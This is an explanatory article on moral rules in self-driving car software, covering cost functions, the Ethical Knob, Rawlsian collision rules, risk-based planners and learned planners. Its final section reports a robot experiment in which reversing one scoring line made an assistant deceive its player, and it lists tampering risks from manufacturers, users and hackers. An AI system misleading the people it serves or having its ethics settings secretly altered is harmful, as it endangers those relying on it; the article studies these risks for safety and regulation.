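# Moral Rules Programmed into Self-Driving Cars: Tampering, Unfair Settings and Regulation

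## What moral rules in a self-driving car are

A self-driving car is a car whose software steers, accelerates and brakes with little or no human input. The software determines how fast the car approaches a crossing, how much distance it leaves behind a lorry and how close it passes to a cyclist, and each of these choices shifts a little risk of injury from some people to others. The moral rules in the car are whatever parts of the software determine these choices. An engineer may have written a rule with ethics in mind, or may have picked a number for comfort or punctuality that has the same kind of effect. Both are *ethics settings*, meaning rules or weights in a car's software that determine how much each person's safety counts when risks conflict. The people affected are the car's occupants and third parties, meaning anyone outside the car whom its driving puts at risk. Third parties usually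 had no say in which cars or software would be used near them.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

The word "self-driving" has no agreed definition, and companies use it for quite different products. For questions of responsibility, the useful distinction is between driver assistance systems and automated driving systems. A driver assistance system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must supervise it and stays responsible. An automated driving system does the whole driving task under set conditions, without human supervision. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades cars from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automation on every road and in all conditions, which no system has reached). Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. Levels 3 and above are automated driving, although at Level 3 a person must still take over when the system prompts them to.

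Moral rules matter below Level 3 too, even though a human answers for what the car does at those levels. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, suggested this early on. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2014) cites a test-track study in which a quarter of the drivers read while the car kept its own lane, even with a researcher present. American highway design guidance allows a driver 200 to 400 metres to perceive and react to something unusual at 100 km/h, or 7 to 14 seconds. Many emergencies are over sooner than that, so the software's choice will often take effect, whoever is legally responsible.

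### What a planner does

*Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars* (Holstein, 2018) describes driving as a loop. Sensors and maps supply a picture of the surroundings, a program calculates possible actions and selects the one with the best outcome, the car carries it out, and the loop begins again. The *planner* is the part of the software that compares possible paths and picks one. It scores each path with a formula called the *cost function* and chooses the path with the lowest score.

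*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that generates a set of candidate paths. For each path, it estimates the risk to every nearby road user by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm the collision would do. It then adds up penalties for risk, slow progress and discomfort, using weights that its designers chose. The car follows the path with the lowest total penalty until the next round of planning.

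A 2015 Google patent, reproduced in part in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016), assigns numbers to the risks of a driving decision. A car is waiting behind a large truck that blocks its view of the traffic light. Moving into the left lane would improve the view but carries some danger, so the patent lists what could go wrong and gives each event a penalty, which is its magnitude multiplied by its probability. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, so the penalty is 1. Losing the information from the camera's present position has the same penalty, with a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10%. The penalties for four kinds of collision total 6.5. If the car was about to turn right at the light, interference with that plan adds 50, nearly eight times the collision total. Goodall cautioned that the figures are only examples,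 and they may not resemble those in a real car. They show how a view about the worth of a pedestrian's safety, relative to a missed turn, enters the software as a number in a table.

Engineers cannot build a planner that leaves such rankings out, because driving always involves risk. By Goodall's figures, a passenger car at 100 km/h needs about three seconds to stop and a loaded articulated lorry about eight, and nobody can predict for that long what everyone nearby will do. A car that accepted no risk would not move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. A planner that accepts some risk also distributes it, because a path further from the oncoming lane is usually closer to the kerb.

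A formula that leaves other people out is not neutral either. According to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, existing risk-based planners estimate risk from the car's own perspective or assume that everyone involved faces the same risk. The risks often differ, since a collision that dents a car can kill a cyclist, and a car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may have an excellent view of a driver who has not seen it. Tolksdorf and colleagues ran 683 simulated scenarios at junctions, at merging points and on a highway, varying whose risk the planner tried to reduce. At one T-junction, the planner turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle when it counted only the car's own risk, but stopped to let the vehicle pass when it counted everyone's.

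Across all scenarios, the second planner increased the risk to its own car by between 7.5% and 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by between 8.4% and 22.3%. A third version, which considered only other people's risk, produced the highest total risk because it put its own car in considerable danger while reducing the risk to others only a little further. The simulated vehicles did not react to the car as human drivers would, so the percentages may not hold on real streets. Still, the first planner put other road users at more risk than the second, even though it contained nothing that anyone would label "ethics".

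### Explicit rules and implied values

Some moral rules are explicit. Goodall described a proposal by the engineers Christian Gerdes and Sarah Thornton for a car that avoids pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. Anyone can read such a rule and object to it. Goodall objected that a car following the ranking strictly might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle, even if braking would make the crash slow and much less severe.

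Other values are implicit in ordinary driving parameters. Goodall's examples are where a car sits in its lane, how much room it leaves a pedestrian, whether that room changes with the pedestrian's behaviour, and how far it stays behind the vehicle ahead. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a review of technical, ethical and regulatory risks, credits the philosopher Patrick Lin with a similar point about emergency braking and passing cyclists. Human drivers make these choices too, mostly without noticing. Someone who speeds to save time puts others at risk for their own benefit, and someone who crosses the centre line to give a cyclist more room takes on some risk for the cyclist's sake. Goodall held that any activity that transfers risk from one person to another involves ethics.

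A human driver's habits affect the few people that driver meets, whereas one parameter in a fleet's software applies on every trip the fleet makes. Goodall took an example from another Google patent, about lane position. A car in the middle lane of a freeway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To keep the expected damage low, it moves slightly away from the truck and towards the small car. The shift is trivial on any one occasion, but over millions of miles truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, without either group having been asked. The engineers who wrote the rule may have thought of it purely as a safety measure.

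Design choices made before the planner runs also imply values. Holstein mentioned the choice between an expensive laser sensor and a cheaper one that performs worse in rain. The cheaper sensor saves the manufacturer money, but part of the additional risk falls on people on the pavement. Some planners also have no cost function that a person could read. When a neural network has learned to drive from examples, its trade-offs are spread over many learned parameters, and outsiders can infer them only from how the car behaves. Goodall saw an advantage in explicit risk calculation because investigators could trace the arithmetic after a crash and adjust it.

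### The trolley problem and the objection to it

Public debate has mostly started from the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed. A runaway tram is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one. In the version for self-driving cars, software replaces the bystander. A child runs into the road in front of a tunnel, and the car must either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill its passenger. The Moral Machine, an online experiment by MIT researchers, put such dilemmas to the public and collected about 40 million answers from 233 countries and territories.

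Goodall suspected that the media favour the trolley problem because it is well known, it offers a manageable number of options, its outcomes are certain and its moral meaning is obvious. Varying its details also helps philosophers find out what people's intuitions depend on, and an extreme case can expose a bad rule. For example, if a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and only one wears a helmet, a car following a rule that minimises total harm would hit the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. This would penalise the more careful rider, which most people would find unfair. Engineers can use thought experiments like this to find such flaws before a crash happens.

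The trolley problem is a poor model of driving, though, because real situations nearly always offer more than two options, and both the outcomes and the sensor readings are uncertain. A car might detect a pedestrian on the pavement with 90% confidence and estimate a 70% chance that she will step out and a 98% chance that the next lane is clear. Whether it should change lanes depends on these probabilities and on how bad each outcome would be. Holstein went further than Goodall and called the trolley framing "grossly misleading", arguing that a dilemma is constructed to have no good answer, while an engineering problem always has better and worse ones.

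Goodall worried partly that if the trolley problem stood for the whole subject, critics could dismiss the ethics of self-driving cars as a waste of time by showing that such dilemmas almost never occur. That objection does not apply to the distribution of risk in everyday driving, which probably accounts for far more of the injuries that software could shift from one person to another. An expert group of the European Commission, whose recommendations Geisslinger and colleagues follow, treats dilemmas as an extreme case of risk management in which every remaining option is very bad.

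### What is on the road in December 2026

Driverless cars are now a routine sight in a number of cities. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, extended its public service to 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By its own count, the company gives more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). California's regulator recorded 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, according to an analysis of its figures (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In China, Baidu's Apollo Go service had reached 30 cities by October, some of them for testing only, and had covered more than 390 million kilometres in automated mode, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), an account of Baidu's quarterly results.

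Waymo's remote staff still helped its cars in California about four times per hundred rides in the third quarter. In November the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

According to Hubbard, 47.9% of the miles that Waymo drove in California in the third quarter had no rider aboard. This matters for moral rules because those trips have no passenger to protect, so any risk of injury falls on third parties alone. Over more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo counts 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The separate pedestrian figure is important because a fall in the total could hide a rise for one group. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told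 Sataua that the software changes constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that older versions drove.

Carmakers already sell driving-style settings, such as Tesla's speed profiles, which let a user choose how fast or assertively the car drives. A *personal ethics setting* would let the owner or passenger choose whose life counts for more. Geisslinger and colleagues leave room in their framework for adjustment to each individual, but say that how far this would be admissible needs further research. Their framework is a research planner that they tested on simulated scenarios, so it is not evidence that any production car offers such a choice. A personal ethics setting would at least have to appear in a menu or manual, whereas a fixed weight could stay hidden in the source code, which Holstein pointed out is typically commercial and closed to the public.

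### Three risks

Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, listed what could go wrong with moral rules in machines in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, 2018). In an experiment shortly before, a very small change to a helpful robot's logic had made it harmful. Winfield had explicit rules in mind, but much of his list also applies to following distances and passing gaps, because they too are values in software.

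- An unscrupulous manufacturer might build in unethical behaviour to exploit its customers or to gain an advantage in the market, much as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions.
- Where users can adjust the ethics settings, an owner or a support engineer might, by mistake or on purpose, choose values that take the machine outside its "ethical envelope", the range within which its behaviour stays acceptable.
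- Hackers might alter the rules, possibly for a whole fleet of driverless cars at once, and Winfield considered this the most serious risk because fixing the rules in the software would not prevent it.

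## How a moral weighting becomes a driving decision

The most direct way to put a moral view into a car's software is to multiply each person's risk by a number for how much that person counts. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposes letting the passenger choose that number with a dial. The passenger chooses this personal ethics setting in advance, and the car applies it if it can no longer avoid harming someone. The dial is only a proposal, but its arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand, and researchers have built and run planners that use much of it.

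### The Ethical Knob

In its simplest form, the knob has three positions. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its own passengers to save people outside. In egoistic mode, it always saves its passengers, even if that means sacrificing other people. In impartial mode, it gives every life the same importance, so it picks the option with the fewest deaths.

Contissa and colleagues tried the modes on three dilemmas from earlier survey research. In one, the car can avoid a pedestrian in the road only by killing its one passenger. The car kills the pedestrian in egoistic mode and the passenger in altruistic mode. Impartial mode produces a tie, so the designers have to decide beforehand whether the car should favour one side or choose at random. In another dilemma, several pedestrians are in the road, and the car kills the passenger in both impartial and altruistic modes. In the remaining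 dilemma, the car must hit either several pedestrians or a single passer-by, and the passenger is in no danger. The car then minimises deaths whatever the knob's setting.

The knob would let people change the weighting from one trip to the next, for instance when they have a child on board, which a weighting fixed at the factory would not allow.

The knob's three positions are enough only if the car can predict with certainty who will die, and in practice it can only estimate probabilities. The continuous version of the knob therefore gives the passenger's life a weight of x, between 0 and 1, and a third party's life a weight of 1 − x. For each option, the car multiplies the weight of the person at risk by the probability that the option kills that person, then chooses the option with the lower score.

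In the worked example, the passenger has set x to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for a third party, so the passenger's life counts one and a half times as much as a third party's. Swerving carries a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger, so it scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Going straight carries a 0.9 chance of killing a third party, so it scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The car swerves, even though the setting favours its passenger. If the third party's chance of death falls to 0.7, going straight scores only 0.28 and the car goes straight.

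The second result depends on the setting. With equal weights of 0.5, the car would have swerved, because swerving would score 0.25 and going straight 0.35. A car with this knob endangers its passenger only when the third party's probability of death, divided by the passenger's, is greater than the passenger's weight divided by the third party's. At x = 0.6 that ratio of weights is 1.5. The third party's risk was 1.8 times the passenger's in the first case, so the car swerved, but only 1.4 times in the second, so it went straight.

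When more people are involved, the car multiplies each score by the number of people at risk. Four passengers at 0.30 each make 1.2, and two third parties at 0.36 each make 0.72, so a car that would have swerved with one person on each side now goes straight. In this simplified model, death is the only harm counted, and each option endangers either passengers or third parties, never both. Contissa and colleagues left regulators and courts to decide how selfish a setting may be and who would be liable for the result.

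### Fewest expected deaths or the best worst case

The knob sets how much the passenger counts against everyone else, but a designer must still decide how to combine risks to several people. The usual, utilitarian method is to add up the expected harm from each option and choose the one with the lowest total. In 2017 the philosopher Derek Leben proposed an alternative based on John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls argued that people choosing rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which position in society they would occupy, would make the worst position as good as possible, a principle known as maximin.

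Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) describes how a car would apply Leben's rule. The software estimates each person's probability of survival under each available action, then chooses the action whose lowest probability is highest. If two actions tie, it compares their next-lowest probabilities, and so on. If they tie on every one, it chooses at random.

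Suppose that braking in lane leaves each of four pedestrians with a 5% chance of survival, while swerving into a wall leaves the lone passenger with a 1% chance. Under Leben's rule, the car brakes, because 5% is better than 1%. Braking causes about 3.8 expected deaths and swerving about one. If the two percentages were swapped, the car would swerve. A car that minimised expected deaths would swerve in both cases.

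The rule therefore favours whoever is most likely to die, and critics could complain that it rewards people for neglecting their own protection. Philosophical Disquisitions replies that such dilemmas are rare, so seat belts and helmets would still be worth wearing on nearly every other occasion. On the four dead pedestrians, Leben answered that any moral rule will produce some counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently.

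Contissa and colleagues were not persuaded and built a case in which the two methods give different answers. A car can go straight, with a 0.9 chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 0.6 chance of killing each of three passers-by. All four lives have equal weight.

| | Go straight | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 1 pedestrian | 3 passers-by |
| Chance of death for each | 0.9 | 0.6 |
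| Expected deaths | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Highest risk to any one person | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Preferred by | Minimising total harm | Leben's rule |

They object to the rule using Rawls's own device, the veil of ignorance. Someone behind the veil does not know which of the four people they will be. If the car swerves, their chance of dying is 1.8 ÷ 4, or 0.45. If it goes straight, the chance is 0.9 ÷ 4, or 0.225, so a rational person would prefer the car to go straight. Contissa and colleagues traced the mistake to treating a risk of death as the injury itself. Someone who dies after running a 0.6 risk is no better off than someone who dies after running a 0.9 risk.

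They found the Rawlsian answer more plausible, though still "very debatable", where the injuries are certain and differ in severity, as in a choice between paralysing both of one person's legs and leaving three people without the use of one leg each. *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) also rejects Leben's answer. Another difficulty is that Rawls's theory distributes "primary goods", things that everyone has reason to want, and a probability of survival may not be one, although survival itself plainly is.

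The objection about the veil is convincing for the four people in the example but less so for traffic as a whole, because it assumes that everyone is equally likely to end up in each position. People who cycle everywhere and never ride in a car do not share the passenger's risks, so a rule that lowers the total risk could leave them worse off year after year.

*Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Millan Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse, 2020) describes a design that lets the user pick one of six ethical theories from a screen. Each theory ranks eight concerns about harm to oneself and to others in a different order. The car uses the chosen ranking only when no safe manoeuvre remains, and it stays within legal limits whichever theory the user has picked.

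### A planner that spreads risk over ordinary driving

All these proposals take effect only when a crash is unavoidable. Geisslinger and colleagues wanted rules that would also govern everyday decisions, such as whether to overtake a cyclist. They posted their planner in 2022 and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2023. Later researchers have criticised it and borrowed from it.

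For each candidate path, the collision probabilities come from a neural network that predicts where other road users are likely to go and how uncertain each prediction is. The harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, comes from a formula that the team fitted to American crash reports. Its main ingredient is the change in speed that a collision would force on each party:

change in A's speed = closing speed × B's mass ÷ (A's mass + B's mass)

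If a car of 1.5 tonnes hits a lorry of 15 tonnes, the car's velocity changes by ten-elevenths of the closing speed and the lorry's by one-eleventh. The angle and point of impact also matter, and the model treats pedestrians and cyclists separately because they have no bodywork around them. The team deliberately left out age, gender and quality of life.

The planner then sorts the paths into four classes: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above a maximum acceptable risk, and valid. It chooses only from the best class available. If passing a group of cyclists would exceed the maximum risk, the car stays behind them. But if no valid path is left, the car may take one that exceeds the maximum.

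Valid paths compete on risk, comfort and progress. If there are none, comfort and progress drop out and the planner considers risk alone. Four terms make up the risk cost:

- The overall risk is the average risk to everyone in the scene. The team calls this the Bayes principle.
- The equality term is the average difference in risk between any two road users.
- The maximin term is the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, with an exponent that can reduce its influence.
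- The responsibility term is a deduction from the overall risk for road users who created the danger themselves.

Each of the first three has its own weight, and the deduction shares the weight of the overall risk. In an invented example, one path gives the passenger a risk of 2 in a thousand and a cyclist 6, while another gives the passenger 5 and the cyclist 4. The first path has the lower average risk, 4 against 4.5, but the second has the smaller difference between the two people, 1 against 4. If the average and the difference have equal weights, the totals are 8 and 5.5, and the car takes the second path, which is worse for its passenger. If the designers cut the equality weight to a tenth of its value, the totals become 4.4 and 4.6, and the car takes the first path, which is worse for the cyclist.

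The maximin term takes its name from Rawls, but it depends only on the severity of harm, whereas Leben's rule compares people's chances of survival. In the case of the pedestrian and the three passers-by, both options would score the same on this term because either could kill someone.

Responsibility has three sources. The first is breaking traffic rules, which the planner detects by calculating the area each road user could legally reach. A collision outside a cyclist's area would be the cyclist's responsibility. The second is mass, which gives motor vehicles a small share of responsibility at all times. The third is the ability to avoid a collision. A driver who could have avoided one, such as the driver behind in a rear-end crash, is more responsible than one who could not. The deduction can never reach 100%, because the car would then ignore the rule-breaker's safety.

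Geisslinger and colleagues compared this "ethical" planner with a "selfish" one that minimised only the car's own risk and a "standard" one that did not consider risk. They ran all three through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. Since most risks were close to zero, the team looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical planner kept the car's own risk close to the selfish planner's and greatly reduced the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Those two groups still faced the most risk because collisions injure them more severely.

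The simulated crashes were weaker evidence, because total harm to third parties was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. The team attributed this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The ethical planner therefore did better at reducing estimated risk than at reducing injuries in the simulated crashes.

The test used equal weights only as an example, and the team said the real values should come from a social consensus. It left out the responsibility term because the simulated traffic followed fixed paths and could not react to the car. The Technical University of Munich, where the team worked, reported that the planner had so far run only in simulation and that road tests with a research vehicle called EDGAR would follow (TUM, 2023).

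### What work in 2025 and 2026 has added

Tolksdorf and colleagues criticized the Munich planner in particular for one-sided risk estimates. Their criticism seems overstated on collision severity, since the Munich harm formula already gives the lighter party the larger change in speed. But they identify a real gap on predictability, because the 2023 planner has no term for the extra danger to a driver who has not noticed the car.

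Their own planner estimates how predictable the car is to others. At one merging point, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers were assumed to predict its path well. When they were assumed to predict it poorly, it slowed down and joined behind the next vehicle, where there was more room. Models of what other drivers expect are still rudimentary, so the researchers set these levels of uncertainty by hand. Their collective cost is the plain average of the car's own risk cost and everyone else's, which is in effect the Ethical Knob set to x = 0.5 and applied continuously.

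Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used three of the Munich terms (overall risk, equality and maximin) to train a driving agent by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. The agent earned rewards for progress and smooth driving but had to keep its accumulated ethical cost below a limit. High-risk moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so the training replayed them more often than they occurred. After training on 1,300 recorded scenarios, the agent was tested on 75 new ones.

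Under the strictest limit, the average risk to others was 0.071 for the agent with the ethical cost, 0.099 for the selfish agent, which counted only its own risk, and 0.398 for the agent with only ordinary driving goals. The ethical agent's own risk was also lower than the selfish agent's (0.029 against 0.041), but it was higher under the loosest limit. In one scenario, the agent with ordinary goals squeezed past a cyclist on a two-way road with oncoming traffic, while the ethical agent stayed behind the cyclist.

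In the same study, Li and Okhrin also trained a simpler agent that lacked the main agent's memory of recent moments. Under all three limits, the ethical version of this agent put other people at more risk on average than its selfish version did, for example 0.213 against 0.158 under the strictest. The differences are small compared with the variation between scenarios. Still, the ethical version had the same written rule as the successful agent, so an inspector could not have told from the rule which of these two agents was safer for a cyclist.

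### Planners learned from driving data

Li and Okhrin wrote their values into the training, but many newer planners learn from recordings of how cars drove and contain no such rule. These end-to-end planners turn camera images more or less directly into a path, and companies such as Wayve are putting them on public roads.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built a small planner of this kind and examined its internal workings. The planner proposes 50 five-second paths, scores each one and picks the path with the lowest score, just as a planner with a written cost function would. But the score is a prediction of how far the path departs from the one the recorded car took. No part of the score represents harm, so if the recorded cars passed close to cyclists, a path that does the same will get a low score.

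Gagvani and colleagues trained a second network to interpret such a model by breaking its internal activity into features. The features fell into four clusters, for left turns, right turns, slow straight driving and fast straight driving. These clusters matched the intended route 98.3% of the time. When the researchers edited the camera images to turn a green light red, particular features responded and the planned path changed from driving on to stopping.

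They then checked whether the features that responded to a red light, a stop sign or an added pedestrian also made the car brake when turned up by hand. The direction matched in 61% of cases, and the correlation was only 0.172. So the method can show that a model is preparing to turn left, but it is far from measuring how the model weighs a pedestrian's risk against a delay. The tests covered a one-camera model whose driving decisions did not affect what happened next, and larger commercial systems may be easier or harder to interpret.

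Setting the values is difficult for a related reason. *READ* (2026) describes a trade-off between older "safety fields", which map the danger around a car using weights that an engineer fixes in advance, and learned planners, in which the link between the surroundings and the chosen action often stays implicit. The *READ* framework trains a planner to produce an explicit risk map, which an engineer could at least inspect. But unlike distance or the position of objects, which a model can learn from measurements, driving risk has no objective ground truth, as *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out. Somebody has to define risk before a network can learn it, so the moral choice is made in the training data.

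Human feedback is another way to set values, but it worked poorly in one study. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes software meant to minimise casualties in 200 crash scenarios by going straight, swerving left or swerving right. When trained partly on people's judgements about which of two actions was more ethical, the software chose the action with the fewest casualties in only 42.5% of test cases. Without the human feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

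Mbrice and colleagues concluded that the raters had rewarded self-sacrifice and that the software had accurately learned this preference. But there were only two raters, and the trained software never swerved left, although that was the correct answer in half of the scenarios. This suggests failed training at least as much as a learned preference for self-sacrifice. Either way, the software did not learn the rule its developers had chosen.

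### Testing values through behaviour

Some developers now build language models into driving systems, and the easiest way to test a language model's values is to question it. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model configurations on up to 10,000 dilemmas each, in the style of the Moral Machine. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, gender and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. Takemoto calculated how much each factor shifted a model's choices and how much the overall pattern differed from that of the Moral Machine's human participants.

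Larger models were closer to people's preferences, but a model ten times the size was only about 21% closer. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially among the smaller ones. Nearly all the models dated from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the newest ones. Closeness to public preferences is also a flawed safety standard, because it rewards a model for sharing the public's preferences about age, gender and status, the kind of personal characteristics that Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately kept out of their planner.

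Written answers may also be a poor guide to behaviour on the road. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that pictures disturb the moral decisions of models that process both images and text, so a model could pass a written questionnaire but choose differently when shown the scene. *CARE-Drive* (2026) tests models on driving scenes, such as a cyclist on a road where overtaking is prohibited. It compares a model's decision with and without a set of human reasons, such as safety, legality and efficiency. It then varies the oncoming traffic, the presence of a car behind and the passenger's hurry to measure how much each one changes the decision.

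*ReactBench-AD* (2026) tests driving models by comparing the paths they plan, rather than by asking them questions. It pairs each real driving scene with a copy that has an object inserted in the car's path, so any difference between the two planned paths must come from the object. The paper argues that existing benchmarks consist mostly of uneventful driving and so leave responses to sudden hazards largely untested. It also reports that, after one part of a driving model was retrained on edited scenes, the model learned to brake for hazards, including kinds it had not met in training, with almost no loss in ordinary driving. Developers can evidently correct a learned planner with well-chosen examples, but they have to run the paired scenes again to find out what it has learned.

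## An experiment in which one changed line made a helpful robot harmful

Values that an engineer has written down are easier to inspect than values spread through a neural network, but Alan Winfield came to think that they are also easier to turn against the people they protect. His evidence is an experiment with two small robots, prompted by a question on BBC radio in 2014 about whether someone who can make an ethical robot could also make an unethical one. Winfield knew this was possible but, as he recalled in *The dark side of ethical robots* (Robohub, 2016), he had not realised how easy it would be.

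Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) described the experiment in a preprint, *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*. A peer-reviewed version with the same title (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) followed at a conference in New Orleans. The experiment is the same in both, but the conclusions differ.

### Two robots and two buttons

The experiment was based on a shell game, a street swindle in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. In the story, the player has a robot assistant, Walter, whose X-ray vision shows it where the ball is. In the laboratory, two marked spots on the floor of a 3 by 2.5 metre arena represented the cups. Two Nao robots, humanoids 60 cm tall, played Walter and the human player.

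Walking onto a spot counted as pressing a button. The correct button earned a reward, and the wrong one brought a penalty. At the start of each run, the researchers told the assistant which button was correct and sent the player towards one of the two. Four overhead cameras tracked both robots 30 times a second, so the assistant did not have to locate the player with its own sensors.

The assistant had an extra piece of software, the Ethical Layer, on top of its ordinary controller. The Ethical Layer could block an action or force one, and it repeated the same three steps about once a second.

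1. It generated five possible actions: walk to the left button, walk to the right button, point at the left button, point at the right button, or do nothing.
2. It predicted where both robots would end up after each action. It inferred the player's goal from the direction in which the player was walking, then extended both paths. If the paths came within half a metre of each other, it predicted that the robots would stop there to avoid a collision. If the action was pointing, it assumed that the player would obey.
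3. It scored each predicted outcome. Each robot got a value between 0 and 1, which rose with its final distance from the wrong button. The curve was steep, from about 0.08 at the wrong button to 0.92 half a metre away, so the value mostly reflected whether that robot had ended up in the wrong place.

One line of code turned the two robots' values into a single score for each action. The assistant carried out the action with the highest score if the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the line that calculated the score between the three experiments.

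| Assistant | What the score counted | Player heads for the correct button | Player heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | The player's outcome | Does nothing, and the player wins | Points to the correct button, and the player changes course and wins |
| Competitive | The assistant's own outcome | Walks to the correct button and blocks the player | Walks to the correct button and lets the player lose |
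| Aggressive | The reverse of the player's outcome | Points to the wrong button, and the player changes course and loses | Does nothing, and the player loses |

The competitive assistant harmed the player only as a side effect of winning the game. The aggressive assistant never walked to the correct button and gained nothing. It misled the player with the same gesture the helpful assistant had used to give good advice, and the gesture worked in both cases because the player followed it.

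### The same knowledge helps and harms

Vanderelst and Winfield called the result "hardly surprising". To help the player, the assistant needs to predict where the player is going, what would change the player's course and which outcome would be bad for the player. An assistant that misleads the player needs the same knowledge. This is an argument about dual use, which means that a technology built for a good purpose can also serve a harmful one.

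They expected the problem to grow as robots improve. A robot will need some understanding of people's weaknesses, preferences and emotions to look after them well, and the better it understands them, the more an unscrupulous person could exploit that understanding. A competitive robot could use it to benefit whoever programmed it, much as some trading software already competes with people on its owner's behalf. They concluded in both versions that preventing misuse is "beyond the scope of engineering" and needs regulation and legislation.

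The experiment supports part of this conclusion. It shows that good design does not guarantee good use, because only one line separated the most helpful of the three assistants from the most harmful. But the researchers did not test any safeguards, so the experiment does not rule out ways for engineers to make misuse harder.

### How far the result carries over to a car

The arena was much simpler than a street. The assistant knew the correct answer from the start and had only five actions to consider. The player was programmed to obey, so the aggressive assistant's bad advice was bound to work. A person would probably stop listening to a robot that had misled them twice.

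The published traces cover three runs of each combination in the table, 18 in all. They are enough to show that the change can produce harmful behaviour, as claimed, but not how reliably it would do so with real people.

Changing one line was enough partly because of how the researchers designed the assistant. They wrote the rule by hand and made everything the assistant did depend on a single score, so reversing that score reversed its behaviour. The experiment shows that a small change can have a large effect. Because the researchers were editing their own code, it does not show how hard it would be for an outsider to make such a change.

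A simple rule can also fail without anyone altering it. *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025) described earlier trials in which a robot had to stop another robot, again standing in for a human, from walking into a danger zone. With only one robot to save, the rescuer succeeded in every run. When a second robot also headed for danger, the rescuer often dithered because it reconsidered its choice every half second. In one run, it could easily have reached one of the two but saved neither.

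Vanderelst and Winfield did not test a vehicle, but the dual-use argument probably applies to cars too, since a car that avoids pedestrians has to predict where they will walk. The car needs that ability with or without ethical rules, so leaving out the rules would not remove the risk that its predictions about people could be misused.

The finding that changing one line made the robot harmful is harder to apply to self-driving cars. The Munich planner combines several rules about risk, and many end-to-end planners have no written ones, so a shell game cannot show how either kind of planner would behave after a change.

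### Winfield's change of mind

Winfield had already changed his mind once about whether robots can be ethical. He had written in an introductory book on robotics that they cannot, but in *Ethical robots* (Robohub, 2013) he described a "slow conversion from sceptic to believer" and thanked his collaborator Michael Fisher for it. He already wondered whether ethical robots would open a Pandora's box, but the danger he had in mind was that people might come to think such robots deserved rights. In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), he judged what he had built to be "not very" ethical.

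The shell game did not immediately change his view. In August 2016, he wrote for Robohub that "the benefits far outweigh the risks" and that with driverless cars "we may have no choice". He proposed making a robot's ethics impossible to hack by having a secure server authenticate them. But according to the preprint of the same year, authentication would probably not deter a determined designer or hacker.

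By February 2018, he doubted that the benefits were greater, writing on Robohub, "Now I'm not so sure". The conference paper, which he wrote with Vanderelst, concluded that even with strong governance, the risk of someone corrupting a robot's ethics raised "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots. Its abstract gives driverless cars as the example.

This change was not based on new data. The 2018 paper added a discussion of who might misuse an ethical robot. The preprint had focused mostly on unscrupulous designers and manufacturers, and the later paper added the other people on Winfield's list of risks, who were users, support engineers and hackers.

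A designer who wants a harmful robot can build one whether or not other people build ethical ones, so the earlier worry gave responsible engineers little reason to avoid doing so. But someone who corrupts an existing robot's ethical rules depends on another person having put them there. Leaving the rules out would remove that opportunity, if a robot without them is in fact harder to make harmful.

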